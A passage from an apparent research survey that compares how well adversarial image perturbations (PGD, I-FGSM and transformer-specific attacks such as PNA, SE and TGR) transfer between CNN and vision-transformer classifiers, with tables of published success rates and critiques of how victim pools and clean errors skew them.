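| PiT | transformer that shrinks its patch grid, as Swin does | 11.7 |
| ViT | transformer | 7.5 |

*Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) uses a ResNet-34 surrogate, half the budget (8/255) and 1,000 images that the models classify correctly. PGD fooled DenseNet-121 on 20.6% of them, Inception-v3 on 20.5%, Swin-T on 12.2% and ViT-S on 8.8%.

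The same experiment tests how much a random start weakens a short attack. Both PGD and I-FGSM took ten steps of a tenth of the budget, a setting in which a random start can leave part of the budget unused. PGD was weaker on DenseNet-121 (20.6% against 24.9%) and slightly weaker on Swin-T (12.2% against 13.5%). On Inception-v3 and ViT-S the two attacks were within 0.2 points of each other, so a study that used only those two victims would have found almost no difference.

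### Transfer within and between families

PGD transfers about equally well within each family. Images crafted on ResNet-50 fooled the other CNNs 34.0% of the time on average, and images crafted on ViT-B fooled the other transformers 31.8% of the time. Transfer between families is weaker, especially from CNNs to transformers. The ResNet-50 images fooled transformers only 3.4% of the time, a tenth of their within-family rate, while the ViT-B images fooled CNNs 11.6% of the time, more than a third of theirs.

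The 2026 results also show better transfer within a family, but the gap is smaller. I-FGSM averaged 29.3% on the three black-box CNNs and 12.3% on the four transformers, a ratio of 2.4 instead of 10. Clean errors may explain some of the difference between the ratios, because Wang and colleagues count all images. If every victim misclassified 5% of clean images, the success rates on the remaining images would be about 25.5% and 7.7%, a ratio of 3.3.

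Success rates on CNNs and transformers also overlap. In the 2026 benchmark, the rate on Inception-v3 is only 2 points higher than on Swin. In the test with the ResNet-34 surrogate, PGD fooled Inception-ResNet-v2 on 9.8% of images, a lower rate than on Swin-T, even though Inception-ResNet-v2 is a CNN with skip connections like the surrogate's.

Spiking networks are a larger exception. PGD images from ViT-B fooled the four spiking networks that Yu and colleagues tested 40.9% of the time, more often than they fooled other transformers. The researchers suspect this is because a spiking neuron's output can change a lot after a tiny change in the input. But they did not exclude images that these networks already misclassified without an attack, which may have raised the figure.

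The asymmetry is harder to check in the 2026 benchmark, which has no I-FGSM results for a ViT surrogate. Its 17 attacks designed for CNN surrogates had a median success rate of 26.1% against the ViT, while its ten attacks designed for transformer surrogates, run on a ViT, had a median of 50.4% against the ResNet-50. The direction agrees with the PGD results, but the attacks differ, and the ResNet-50 may misclassify more clean images than the ViT.

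Victims' errors on clean images cannot fully explain the differences in reported success. *On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples* (Mahmood, Mahmood and Van Dijk, 2021) used only images that both models in a pair classified correctly. On ImageNet, adversarial images generated on ViT-L still fooled a ResNet-like CNN with large-scale pretraining 34.3% of the time, while those generated on that CNN fooled ViT-L 11.8% of the time.

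### VGG as an easy victim and Inception-v3 as a hard one

With a ViT-B surrogate, VGG-16 was the easiest of the four CNNs to fool and Inception-v3 the hardest. With a ResNet-50 surrogate, DenseNet-121 was easier to fool than VGG-16, probably because it has skip connections like the surrogate, and Inception-v3 was again much harder to fool. In the 2026 benchmark, VGG-16 was the easiest of the three black-box CNNs to fool and Inception-v3 the hardest.

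VGG-16 can also be the easiest victim when an attack uses several surrogates. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) lists results for 17 victims, nine of them transformers. A plain ensemble attack with I-FGSM fooled VGG-16 most often, on 35.5% of images. It was also the easiest victim for three of the four more elaborate ensemble attacks listed beside it.

Part of VGG's apparent weakness in some papers may come from images it misclassifies even without an attack. On ImageNet, VGG-16 classifies 71.5% of images correctly and Inception-v3 78.0%, so a study that counts all images could start with a difference of about 6.5 points. This doesn't apply to Yu and colleagues, who filtered their images and still found VGG-16 more than three times as easy to fool with attacks made on the ResNet-50.

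Inception-v3's larger input size may have made it somewhat harder to fool, because enlarging the images could blur the perturbation. Wang and colleagues resize all images to 224 × 224 and still fool Inception-v3 only about half as often as the other two CNNs, so enlargement is unlikely to be the main reason. Yu and colleagues suggest that the cause is the way Inception-v3 splits large convolutions into smaller ones, but they do not test this.

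In the ResNet-34 results, PGD's success rates on Inception-v3 and DenseNet-121 are only 0.1 points apart, which seems to contradict the pattern, but better attacks show a larger gap. I-FGSM was 4.3 points more successful on DenseNet-121 than on Inception-v3. PGN, which looks for flat maxima of the loss, fooled DenseNet-121 on 77.3% of images and Inception-v3 on 59.5%. A weak attack with a small budget may fool the two victims on too few images to show a difference between them.

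*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (Su, Zhang et al., 2018) compared all 306 surrogate-victim pairs among 18 ImageNet CNNs. Adversarial images made on VGG networks transferred well to all the other models, while images from most other networks transferred only within their own family, such as from one ResNet to another. VGG was therefore a good surrogate, but this doesn't imply that it was an easy victim.

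Later evidence on VGG as a surrogate is mixed. Yu and colleagues tested seven surrogates, and PGD on VGG-16 fooled the most models per image, 5.49 out of 18. This probably overstates how widely the images transfer, because the count includes VGG-16 itself and two spiking networks converted from a VGG-16. Li and colleagues tested I-FGSM on VGG-19 in TA-Bench, where half of the ten main models are not CNNs. It fooled the other nine models only 8.8% of the time. VGG-19 ranked sixth among the ten surrogates.

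VGG's weakness seems to be specific to adversarial images made on other models. Across the models that Su and colleagues tested, direct attacks needed smaller changes to fool more accurate networks. By that trend, VGG-16 should be slightly harder to attack directly than Inception-v3.

### Does Swin behave like ViT?

Swin and ViT victims often give different results, although many papers group them together as transformers. The difference is clearest when the attack is computed on a ViT. In the PGD results, adversarial images computed on ViT-B fooled Swin-B only 14.0% of the time, a lower rate than for any other transformer or for VGG-16.

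With a CNN surrogate, it is less clear whether the two differ:

| Source and attack (success or fooling rate in %) | Swin | ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues, PGD from ResNet-50 | 2.9 (Swin-B) | 2.3 (ViT-B) |
| Wang and colleagues, I-FGSM from ResNet-50 | 15.7 (size not given) | 7.5 (size not given) |
| *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, PGD from ResNet-34 | 12.2 (Swin-T) | 8.8 (ViT-S) |

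The base versions differ by only 26 images out of 5,000. Swin is clearly easier to fool in the other two rows, one of which uses the tiny Swin. Swin's size, training or clean errors may matter more here than its windows and patch hierarchy.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* reports that the plain ensemble attack fooled Swin-B on 9.9% of images, the lowest rate among the 17 victims, and ViT-B on 16.0%. Swin can therefore be easier to fool than ViT, equally hard or harder, depending on the surrogates and the version.

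ViT and Swin differ more consistently as surrogates than as victims. Replacing ViT-B with Swin-B as the surrogate roughly halves the attack's success in both benchmarks. In the first, PGD on Swin-B fooled an average of 2.66 of the 18 models per image, compared with 5.11 for ViT-B. In TA-Bench, I-FGSM fooled the other models 5.2% of the time on Swin-B and 9.7% on ViT-B.

### How the victim pool sets the average

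The ResNet-50 results of Yu and colleagues show how much an average can move without any change to the attack:

| Victims in the average | Number of victims | Mean PGD fooling rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 3 | 34.0 |
| CNNs and transformers | 10 | 12.6 |
| CNNs, transformers, spiking and dynamic networks | 17 | 19.6 |

Adding seven transformers to the victims cuts the mean success rate by almost two thirds. Adding the spiking and dynamic networks raises it again, because the spiking networks are easy to fool. All three means are correct black-box averages for the same 5,000 images.

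If the pool contains only CNNs and transformers, the overall mean is

w · C + (1 − w) · T

where C and T are the averages for the two families and w is the share of CNNs in the pool. With C = 34.0% and T = 3.4%, every ten percentage points of the pool that move from CNNs to transformers lower the mean by about 3 points. A paper that reports only the mean is therefore reporting its own choice of w along with the strength of the attack.

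The mean of 12.6% also describes the individual victims poorly. Only Inception-v3 is close to it. Two others are above 40%, and the remaining seven are below 9%.

The choice of w can even decide which surrogate looks better. On the nine CNN and transformer victims that the two surrogates have in common, PGD from the ResNet-50 averages 34.0% on CNNs and 3.6% on transformers. From ViT-B, the averages are 12.1% and 31.8%. The overall means are equal when

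34.0w + 3.6(1 − w) = 12.1w + 31.8(1 − w)

which gives w ≈ 0.56. If additional models behaved like their family's average, a pool of six CNNs and four transformers would favour the ResNet-50, by 21.8% to 20.0%. With five of each, ViT-B would lead by 21.9% to 18.8%.

A similar problem affects comparisons between attacks. SGM and LinBP, which both change how the gradient is computed, look almost equal over the ten CNN and transformer victims. Their family averages are quite different:

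| Attack from ResNet-50 (fooling rate in %) | 3 CNNs | 7 transformers | All 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinBP | 80.0 | 11.4 | 32.0 |
| SGM | 70.8 | 16.3 | 32.6 |

LinBP is better by 9 points on CNNs, and SGM is better by 5 points on transformers. They nearly tie in the last column only because the victims happen to include seven transformers and three CNNs. Anyone attacking or defending a known type of model needs the two separate columns.

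Family averages stay the same when a researcher adds models from the other family, so they are easier to compare across papers. They still depend on which models represent each family. Removing Inception-v3 would raise the PGD average for CNNs from 34.0% to 45.0%. With so few victims, it is best to report each victim's rate as well.

### Whether the gap survives a stronger attack

PGD is weak enough that a low success rate against a victim might only reflect a poor attack. Li and colleagues ran a harder test that combined SGM with their strongest optimisation back-end, which uses momentum and several random changes to the image, at a budget of 8/255. The following table gives the remaining accuracy and the success rate for each victim except MLP-Mixer, which is neither a convolutional network nor a transformer.

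| Victim (in %) | Accuracy, ResNet-50 surrogate | Success, ResNet-50 surrogate | Accuracy, ViT-B surrogate | Success, ViT-B surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.7 | 97.3 | 28.3 | 71.7 |
| Inception-v3 | 7.9 | 92.1 | 36.4 | 63.6 |
| ResNet-50 | – | – | 30.0 | 70.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 28.5 | 71.5 | 33.7 | 66.3 |
| EfficientNetV2-M | 29.4 | 70.6 | 37.2 | 62.8 |
| BEiT-B | 36.8 | 63.2 | 15.6 | 84.4 |
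| DeiT-B | 47.6 | 52.4 | 28.8 | 71.2 |
| Swin-B | 47.7 | 52.3 | 23.3 | 76.7 |
| ViT-B | 48.3 | 51.7 | – | – |
| **Average of the CNNs** | 17.1 | 82.9 | 33.1 | 66.9 |
| **Average of the transformers** | 45.1 | 54.9 | 22.5 | 77.5 |

The transformers no longer look safe, since attacks from a ResNet-50 fool each of them on more than half of the images, at half the budget that Yu and colleagues allowed PGD. The success rate of these attacks is still 28 percentage points higher on CNNs than on transformers, close to the 31 points for PGD. But the rate on CNNs is only about 1.5 times the rate on transformers, compared with ten times for PGD.

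These two benchmarks use different victims and budgets, so it helps to compare CNNs and transformers within one benchmark. When Wang and colleagues replaced I-FGSM with SGM and momentum, the average success rate rose from 29.3% to 64.9% on the three black-box CNNs and from 12.3% to 33.9% on the four transformers. The gap grew from 17 to 31 percentage points, while the ratio fell from 2.4 to 1.9. Whether a stronger attack "closes the gap" can therefore depend on whether the gap is measured as a difference or a ratio.

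The asymmetry also persists in the TA-Bench results, where images crafted on the ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B 51.7% of the time and images crafted on ViT-B fooled the ResNet-50 70.0% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that transformers usually make better surrogates, but this depends on the attack. With plain I-FGSM, the ResNet-50 was the best of their ten surrogates.

The other two patterns need some correction. VGG-19 is still the easiest CNN to fool from either surrogate, but from the ResNet-50 surrogate, Inception-v3 is easier to fool than the newer CNNs ConvNeXt-B and EfficientNetV2-M. ConvNeXt borrows some design principles from transformers. Inception-v3 is a hard victim mainly compared with other old CNNs, and a pool of only old CNNs will make transfer between CNNs look easier than it is today.

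When the surrogate is a ResNet-50, Swin-B is fooled at nearly the same rate as ViT-B and DeiT-B. When the surrogate is ViT-B, Swin-B is easier to fool than DeiT-B, even though DeiT-B has the same architecture as the surrogate. With PGD, DeiT-B was easier to fool than Swin-B. Swin's position among the transformers changes with the surrogate and the attack, so it would be rash to treat it as a fixed property of its architecture.

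Some attacks that are strong on CNNs still leave a large gap between CNN and transformer victims. With a ResNet-152 surrogate, the generation-based attack GAPF fooled VGG-19 on 93.8% of images in TA-Bench, but Swin-B on only 19.7% and ViT-B on 14.2%. In the 2026 benchmark, the OPS attack fooled VGG-16 on 98.8% of images and ViT on 90.6%, so attacks made with a CNN surrogate can also transfer well to transformers.

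### High transfer rates on medical images

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) reports very different results for four CNNs and three transformers tested on microscope images of tissue, photographs of skin, retinal images and chest X-rays. The black-box success rate was 91.1% to 93.4% for every pair of transformers, including ViT and Swin, and 72.0% to 82.4% for pairs of CNNs. Inception-v3 was the easiest CNN to fool and ResNet-50 the hardest.

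These rates seem to contradict the finding that PGD transfers poorly. The six attacks that use a single surrogate, from one-step FGSM to the more elaborate VMI-FGSM, all averaged black-box success rates between 80.5% and 81.4%. The rates are consistent with the gap between families, since Curl and colleagues tested transfer only from CNN to CNN and from transformer to transformer.

Curl and colleagues varied the perturbation budget from 2/255 to 32/255, but black-box success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% for CNNs and between 91.4% and 92.8% for transformers. They interpret this as evidence that success and perturbation size measure different things. Such stable rates would also be expected if the victims had misclassified most of the images before the attack.

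The reported success may well include mistakes the models would have made without an attack. The study used models trained on ImageNet, whose labels are objects and animals, and did not train them further on the medical images. The medical datasets have 5, 7, 9 and 14 classes of tissue or disease. A model that guessed at random among five equally common classes would be wrong 80% of the time, and among nine, 89%. The study computed success over the entire test set, so every such mistake would count as a successful attack.

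Suppose the victims' clean error were 80% and the attack caused errors on 5% of the images they had classified correctly. The reported success rate would be

80% + 20% × 5% = 81%

Clean error rates this high would also explain why momentum made almost no difference here, although it helps considerably on ImageNet. The success rate on unaltered images would show whether clean error is in fact this high.

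A seventh attack did better, with 92.3% black-box success. It combined the gradients of all the surrogates in a family, and the victims came from the same family. The attack therefore probably used the victim's own gradient, which would make this a white-box result.

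## Why do CNNs and transformers share so few PGD adversarial images?

Most ImageNet photos have a perturbation within the usual budget that fools a CNN and a transformer at once. Mahmood and colleagues demonstrated this with an attack called SAGA, which adds up the gradients of both models at every step, after multiplying the transformer's gradient by a map of its attention. They ran it against a ViT-L and a large CNN, with one of the two picked at random to classify each image, and it succeeded 91.8% of the time. If this is the average of the two models' success rates, the share of images that fooled both was at least

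2 × 91.8% − 100% = 83.6%

SAGA needs the gradients of both models, so this is a white-box result. PGD on a single model rarely finds a perturbation that fools both, especially when the surrogate is a CNN and the victim is a transformer. The proposed explanations concern the models' building blocks, their patch sizes, gradients that fit the surrogate's attention layers, the use of fine image detail, and training.

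### Transfer between ViT, ResNet and Big Transfer models

Mahmood and colleagues compared seven ImageNet models in 2021: three ViTs, two ordinary ResNets and two Big Transfer (BiT) models. BiT is a ResNet-style CNN that, like the ViTs, was trained first on ImageNet-21K, a much larger photo collection, and then on the usual ImageNet. It is a useful test case because it shares its convolutions with ResNet and its training data with ViT.

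For each pair of models, they took 1,000 images that both classified correctly and attacked them with FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM at a budget of 0.062, or just under 16/255. They recorded only the highest of the three success rates, so PGD alone would score lower in many cases. Averaged by family, the results are:

| Surrogate (success rate in %) | ViT victims | BiT victims | ResNet victims |
|---|---|---|---|
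| ViT | 59.3 | 32.6 | 36.7 |
| BiT | 9.9 | 26.5 | 17.6 |
| ResNet | 23.7 | 40.2 | 88.1 |

Shared training data does not seem to make models vulnerable to the same adversarial images. ViTs and BiT share training data, but images made to fool ViTs don't fool BiT more often than they fool ResNet, and images made to fool BiT don't fool ViTs more often than ResNet images do.

Shared convolutions don't guarantee transfer, since images made on BiT fooled the ResNets only 17.6% of the time. BiT seems to be a poor surrogate in general. PGD always fools both BiT models when it attacks them directly, but images made on one fooled the other only about a quarter of the time. The 9.9% success rate of BiT images on ViTs may therefore be due as much to BiT as to the differences between CNNs and transformers.

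These models cover three of the four combinations of architecture and training data. The fourth is a transformer without large-scale pretraining, and DeiT-B comes close to it. DeiT-B has the same architecture as ViT-B, though Wei and colleagues note that its training also transfers knowledge from CNNs. Even so, it was not noticeably easier to fool with adversarial images made on a CNN. In tests by Yu and colleagues, PGD from a ResNet-50 fooled DeiT-B on 2.38% of images and ViT-B on 2.34%. ViT-B's pretraining data are therefore unlikely to explain its resistance to these images.

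Random differences between training runs are an even less likely cause. On CIFAR-10, Mahmood and colleagues trained a second copy of each model and tested adversarial images made on one copy against the other. Images made on one ResNet-56 fooled the second 85.9% of the time. For the ViT and BiT models, the rates ranged from 89.6% to 100%, although those copies may have started from the same pretrained weights.

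### Different building blocks

Yu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to architecture. They argue that adversarial images made on CNNs transfer worst to transformers because attention differs more from convolution than anything else they tested. Their spiking and dynamic networks, which are based on CNNs, are easier to fool with these images.

Models that mix CNN and transformer designs offer a better test. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers with Token Gradient Regularization*, ran MI-FGSM on four surrogate transformers and tested the resulting images on seven other transformers and four ordinary CNNs. Among the surrogates, PiT has a CNN-like shrinking patch grid and Visformer has convolutional layers, while CaiT is a deeper relative of ViT.

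| Surrogate (average success rate in %) | Transformer victims | CNN victims | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 49.9 | 29.0 | 20.9 |
| CaiT-S | 70.1 | 43.7 | 26.4 |
| PiT-B | 36.7 | 32.0 | 4.7 |
| Visformer-S | 42.5 | 40.8 | 1.7 |

The gap almost disappears when Visformer is the surrogate. Its images fooled plain ViT-B only 28.1% of the time, less often than they fooled any of the four CNNs. This would be expected if the building blocks matter and "transformer" is too broad a label for a model that is half convolutional. But the four surrogates also differ in training and size, so the comparison is only correlational.

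The 2021 study found mixed results for a hybrid model that combines ResNet layers with attention layers. On CIFAR-10, its adversarial images fooled ordinary ResNets 27.9% of the time, compared with 15.7% for images from three pure ViTs. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, the hybrid had no advantage, with a rate of 10.5% compared with 10.8% for the ViTs.

It is also unclear whether attention is the building block that matters. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into patches, as ViT does, but passes information between them through fully connected layers instead of attention. In the harder test that Li and colleagues ran with SGM and their strongest back-end, adversarial images made on ResNet-50 fooled MLP-Mixer 61.3% of the time, within the range for transformers (51.7% to 63.2%) and below that for CNNs (70.6% to 97.3%). With images made on ViT-B, the rate was 74.1%, again within the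 transformers' range and higher than for any CNN. This is only one model, but its results suggest that cutting the image into patches, or combining information from distant parts of it early on, could be as important as attention.

### Patch size and image size

Yu and colleagues found that patch size affects transfer between transformers more than model size does, and that transfer is very high when the patches are the same size. In the CIFAR-10 results of Mahmood and colleagues, transfer between ViT-B and ViT-L with 16-pixel patches averaged 83.7%. Transfer between either of these models and a ViT-B with 32-pixel patches averaged 68.1%. Most of that drop occurred in one direction. Images made on the 32-pixel ViT-B fooled the 16-pixel ViT-B 84.1% of the time, while the rate from the 16-pixel ViT-B to the 32-pixel one was 57.1%.

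A transformer's patch grid doesn't explain much about why its adversarial images rarely fool CNNs, which have no patches. If it did, changing the patch size should change the success rate in some regular way. On CIFAR-10, images from the ViT-B with large patches fooled the ResNets somewhat more often than images from the one with small patches (19.3% against 14.0%). But Yu and colleagues found no pattern when they transferred adversarial ImageNet images from ViTs with different patch sizes to CNNs.

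The size of the whole image can have a much larger effect. Mahmood and colleagues tested two versions of ViT-L, one taking 224 × 224 images and the other 512 × 512. Adversarial images made on the 224-pixel version fooled ViT-B 90.9% of the time. Those made on the 512-pixel version fooled it only 28.0% of the time, about as often as they fooled a ResNet-50 (28.4%). Changing the input size thus reduced transfer about as much as one would expect from changing the model family. This may be partly because shrinking a finished 512-pixel image blurs the perturbation. Comparisons between families can therefore mislead if the models also take images of different sizes, but in the main PGD results ResNet-50 and ViT-B both take 224-pixel images.

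### Gradients that fit the attention layers

PGD's gradient might also depend on details of the surrogate's attention that no other model shares. Researchers can test this more directly than the explanations above by keeping the surrogate fixed and changing only how the attack computes its gradient. Three attacks designed for transformers do this in different ways.

**Pay No Attention (PNA).** Wei and colleagues proposed to ignore the part of the gradient that passes through the attention weights. Let Z be the table of numbers that enters an attention layer, with one row per patch. The layer first computes the attention weights A, which determine how much each patch takes from every other patch:

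A = softmax( (ZW_Q)(ZW_K)ᵀ / √d )

Here W_Q, W_K and W_V are learned weights, d is a fixed size, and softmax turns each row into positive shares that add up to 1. The layer then computes V = ZW_V and returns the mixture A · V. A small change in Z affects this output in two ways:

change in output ≈ A · (change in V) + (change in A) · V

PNA keeps the first term and sets the second to zero in every attention layer. The model still classifies the image with its usual attention weights, but the attack treats those weights as constants when it backpropagates from the loss to the pixels.

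Dropping the second term can reverse the direction in which a pixel value changes. Suppose the first term contributes +2 to the gradient for one pixel value and the second contributes −3. The full gradient is −1, so PGD lowers the value. PNA uses only the +2, so it raises the value.

Wei and colleagues divided the 12 attention blocks of a ViT-B into three groups and tried all eight ways of keeping or dropping the attention gradient in each group. Adversarial images transferred worst when the full gradient was kept and best when all of it was dropped, which is the method they call PNA. I-FGSM with the full gradient had an average success rate of 27.0% on other transformers and 10.6% on CNNs. PNA raised these averages to 42.5% and 18.8%.

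Attention may not explain all of this gain. In the same experiment, using a loss term that rewards larger perturbations instead of PNA was enough on its own to raise the averages to 37.8% and 16.6%. The attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so pixels with unstable gradient signs left much of the budget unused. PNA may have helped partly by making the signs more stable.

**Self-Ensemble (SE).** ViT carries one extra list of numbers alongside those for the 196 patches. This "class token" collects information from the patches as it passes through the 12 blocks, and the final classifier reads only the class token that leaves the last block. SE applies the same classifier to the class token after every block, which gives 12 predictions, most of them from an unfinished computation. It then adds up the 12 losses:

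L_SE = L(h(c₁), y) + L(h(c₂), y) + … + L(h(c₁₂), y)

where c₁ to c₁₂ are the class tokens and h is the classifier. The attack follows the gradient of this sum, so a perturbation that works only through the last few blocks scores less well. In effect, the attacker gets an ensemble of 12 related surrogates from a single model. Wei and colleagues point out that SE works poorly on transformers with few class tokens or none.

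Yu and colleagues added each method to PGD with ViT-B as the source model, using 40 steps and a perturbation budget of 16/255. With that many steps, unused budget should matter much less.

| Victim (fooling rate in %) | PGD | PGD + PNA | PGD + SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 17.0 | 26.1 | 30.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.2 | 16.7 | 14.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 11.4 | 17.3 | 16.3 |
| Inception-v3 | 7.8 | 11.5 | 10.9 |
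| ViT-S | 57.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| ViT-L | 36.4 | 37.8 | 32.0 |
| DeiT-B | 29.5 | 38.4 | 32.6 |
| Swin-B | 14.0 | 16.2 | 9.6 |
| **Average of the 4 CNNs** | 11.6 | 17.9 | 18.1 |
| **Average of 6 transformers, with DeiT-T and DeiT-S** | 31.8 | 39.4 | 37.4 |

Removing the attention gradient with PNA improves transfer to every victim, so that gradient contains something specific to ViT-B. The average rose by 6.3 points on CNNs and 7.6 on transformers, which left the gap between the families at about 20 points. CNNs gained more in relative terms, but only because they started from a lower rate. If the attention gradient were the main reason for the gap, removing it should have helped transfer to CNNs much more than to other transformers. It seems to be more specific to ViT-B than to transformers as a group.

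SE is harder to interpret. Yu and colleagues conclude that both methods improve transfer to all victims, but in their own figures SE lowered the transfer rate on Swin-B and ViT-L while nearly doubling it on VGG-16. Swin has no class token, which might explain its drop, but ViT-L has one. SE's effect therefore does not divide neatly between CNNs and transformers.

In Token Gradient Regularization (TGR), Zhang and colleagues keep the attention gradient but reduce its extreme values. A token here is the list of numbers for one patch, or the class token. As the gradient passes back through the network, TGR adjusts it in three places in each block: the attention weights, the step that computes the inputs to attention, and the fully connected layers that follow.

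1. It multiplies the gradient by a factor below 1, which is 0.25 for the attention weights and the fully connected layers and 0.75 for the inputs to attention.
2. In each channel, it finds the tokens with the largest and the smallest gradient.
3. It sets those entries to zero. In the table of attention weights, it clears the whole row and column of each extreme entry.
4. It passes the result back to the previous layer and, at the end, uses the sign of the pixel gradient for the next step as usual.

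TGR is based on the idea that a few extreme gradient values often reflect unstable features of one model, and that their influence grows during backpropagation to the pixels. With MI-FGSM on ViT-B, gradient variance rose from 7.5 in the last blocks to 70.9 in the first. With TGR, it rose only from 1.7 to 6.6.

Zhang and colleagues also tested each of the three adjustments on its own. Their average for transformers includes the ViT-B surrogate, so the figures below are recalculated without it, assuming that every attack fooled it on every image.

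| Where TGR acts (average success rate in %) | 7 black-box transformers | 4 CNNs |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (MI-FGSM) | 49.9 | 29.0 |
| Attention weights | 62.7 | 38.1 |
| Inputs to attention | 59.0 | 33.7 |
| Fully connected layers | 51.2 | 30.0 |
| All three | 69.8 | 42.7 |

The attention weights matter most, which agrees with the PNA results. But damping again doesn't narrow the gap, which grows from 21 to 27 points. The same kind of damping also works on a surrogate without attention. When Zhang and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-152, the success rate on Inception-ResNet-v2 rose from 50.8% to 67.6%. Extreme gradients seem to be a general source of overfitting that is strong in attention layers.

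Attention gradients can't be the main explanation, because the gap is widest when the surrogate is a CNN, and a ResNet-50 has no attention layers for PGD to overfit.

### Fine detail and image frequencies

Another hypothesis is that CNNs rely more on high frequencies (rapid changes from one pixel to the next), while transformers rely more on low frequencies (gradual changes across larger areas). PGD on a CNN would then produce mostly fine-grained noise that has little effect on a transformer.

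A direct test would restrict the perturbation to certain frequencies and measure the effect on CNNs and transformers separately. Comparing PGD with the translation-invariant attack (TI) is a rough substitute. TI averages the gradient over shifted copies of the image, which Yu and colleagues describe as essentially blurring the gradient. Blurring removes fine detail, so the comparison gives some idea of how much that detail contributes.

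| Surrogate and victims (average fooling rate in %) | PGD | TI |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to 3 CNNs | 34.0 | 28.8 |
| ResNet-50 to 7 transformers | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| ViT-B to 6 transformers | 31.8 | 20.6 |
| ViT-B to 4 CNNs | 11.6 | 11.2 |

Blurring reduced transfer within each family, by about a third for ViT-B, but hardly changed transfer between families. This fits a version of the hypothesis in which the fine detail of a perturbation works mainly on models similar to the surrogate. It doesn't fit the idea that only CNNs depend on such detail, since blurring reduced transfer more for the transformers than for the CNNs.

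Blurring also did very little to make ResNet-50 images work on transformers, raising their success rate only from 3.4% to 4.6%. Wei and colleagues argue instead that TI gives weak results between transformers because it exploits the tendency of CNNs to respond to a pattern in the same way wherever it appears, which is much weaker in transformers. The figures can't distinguish between the two explanations, so the role of frequencies remains a conjecture.

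### Training with the architecture held fixed

Comparisons of already trained models can't fully separate the effects of architecture from those of training. The effect of the surrogate's training is easier to isolate, because researchers can train the same architecture in several ways and use each version to attack the same victim models.

Li and colleagues point to ViT-B, DeiT-B and BEiT-B, which share an architecture but were trained differently. As surrogates in TA-Bench, they have the following average success rates on the other nine main models:

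| Surrogate (success rate in %) | I-FGSM | Strongest back-end | Strongest back-end + SE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 9.7 | 67.3 | 64.1 |
| DeiT-B | 9.7 | 63.4 | 81.4 |
| BEiT-B | 10.4 | 66.3 | 75.3 |

They conclude that training can be crucial for transfer. For PGD-like attacks, these three models give little support to that view, since their I-FGSM results are almost the same. The differences become large only with SE, which raises the success rate by 18 points on DeiT-B but lowers it by 3 on ViT-B. Results from transformer-specific attacks on one ViT-B may therefore not hold for the same architecture with different training.

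The evidence from ResNet-50 is much stronger. Li and colleagues tested several methods that retrain or fine-tune the surrogate, including RFA, which uses adversarial training.

| Training of the ResNet-50 surrogate (success rate in %) | I-FGSM | Strongest back-end |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 12.2 | 64.3 |
| RFA, adversarial training | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| DRA, fine-tuning to push adversarial images away from natural ones | 51.5 | 48.9 |
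| LGV, several models from fine-tuning at a high learning rate | 25.2 | 68.2 |
| MoreBayesian, fine-tuning to obtain a range of plausible models | 36.6 | 72.9 |

Adversarially training the surrogate more than quadrupled the success rate of I-FGSM, while the rate ranged only from 4.5% to 12.2% across the ten main surrogates. For a basic attack, how the surrogate was trained can therefore matter far more than its architecture. With the stronger back-end, adversarial training was a disadvantage, perhaps because the random changes to the image already have much of the same effect. These averages combine CNNs and transformers, so they don't show whether the gap between them changed.

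Jiang and Chen report separate results for each victim. In the MI-FGSM test described earlier, they also used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 as the surrogate:

| Victim (success rate in %) | Ordinary surrogate | Adversarially trained surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 86.0 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 66.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | 34.9 | 82.3 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 68.6 |
| **Average of the CNNs** | 50.1 | 76.5 |
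| **Average of the transformers** | 37.9 | 75.5 |

Both columns use a convolutional surrogate, but the gap falls from about 12 points to 1. Success rates no longer group by victim family, with ViT now close to Inception-v3 and Swin close to ConvNeXt. Clean errors don't explain the change. Given the clean error rates estimated earlier, the success rate on images the victim originally classified correctly rises from about 19% to 78% on ViT and from 28% to 62% on Swin.

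This is the best evidence that a convolutional surrogate doesn't have to produce images that work mainly on CNNs. An ordinary ResNet-50 has probably learned some features that transformers also use, but features they don't use dominate its gradient. Adversarial training suppresses features that a small perturbation can easily flip, and the remaining ones may be more widely shared. Jiang and Chen similarly suggest that robust training aligns the gradient with meaningful image content, but they call this "a reading, not a measured claim". Their experiment shows that training changes the gap, but not why. It also tests only two victims per family, so the remaining gap of 1 point is imprecise, and it uses momentum, so plain PGD might leave a larger gap.

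Too much adversarial training of the surrogate can make attacks transfer less well. On CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM images made on an ordinary ResNet-18 fooled two ordinary CNNs 83.9% of the time, but those made on two adversarially trained surrogates fooled them only 29.1% and 24.9% of the time. When Jiang and Chen varied the strength of the adversarial training, transfer peaked at a low level of robustness, as earlier researchers had found. A strongly robust surrogate may have too little in common with the ordinary models it is meant to imitate.

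## How much do newer attacks gain over PGD in a fair comparison?

Newer attacks can transfer much better than PGD even with the same amount of computation. In TA-Bench, combining momentum with random changes to the image raised the average success rate from 8.42% for I-FGSM to 57.58%, and both attacks computed one gradient per step. How much any single published method contributes is harder to establish, because many papers compare a new method with a weak baseline or give it more computation than the methods it is compared with.

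### Matching the number of gradients

An iterative attack spends most of its running time on gradients, so a simple measure of its cost is

gradients per image = number of steps × gradients per step

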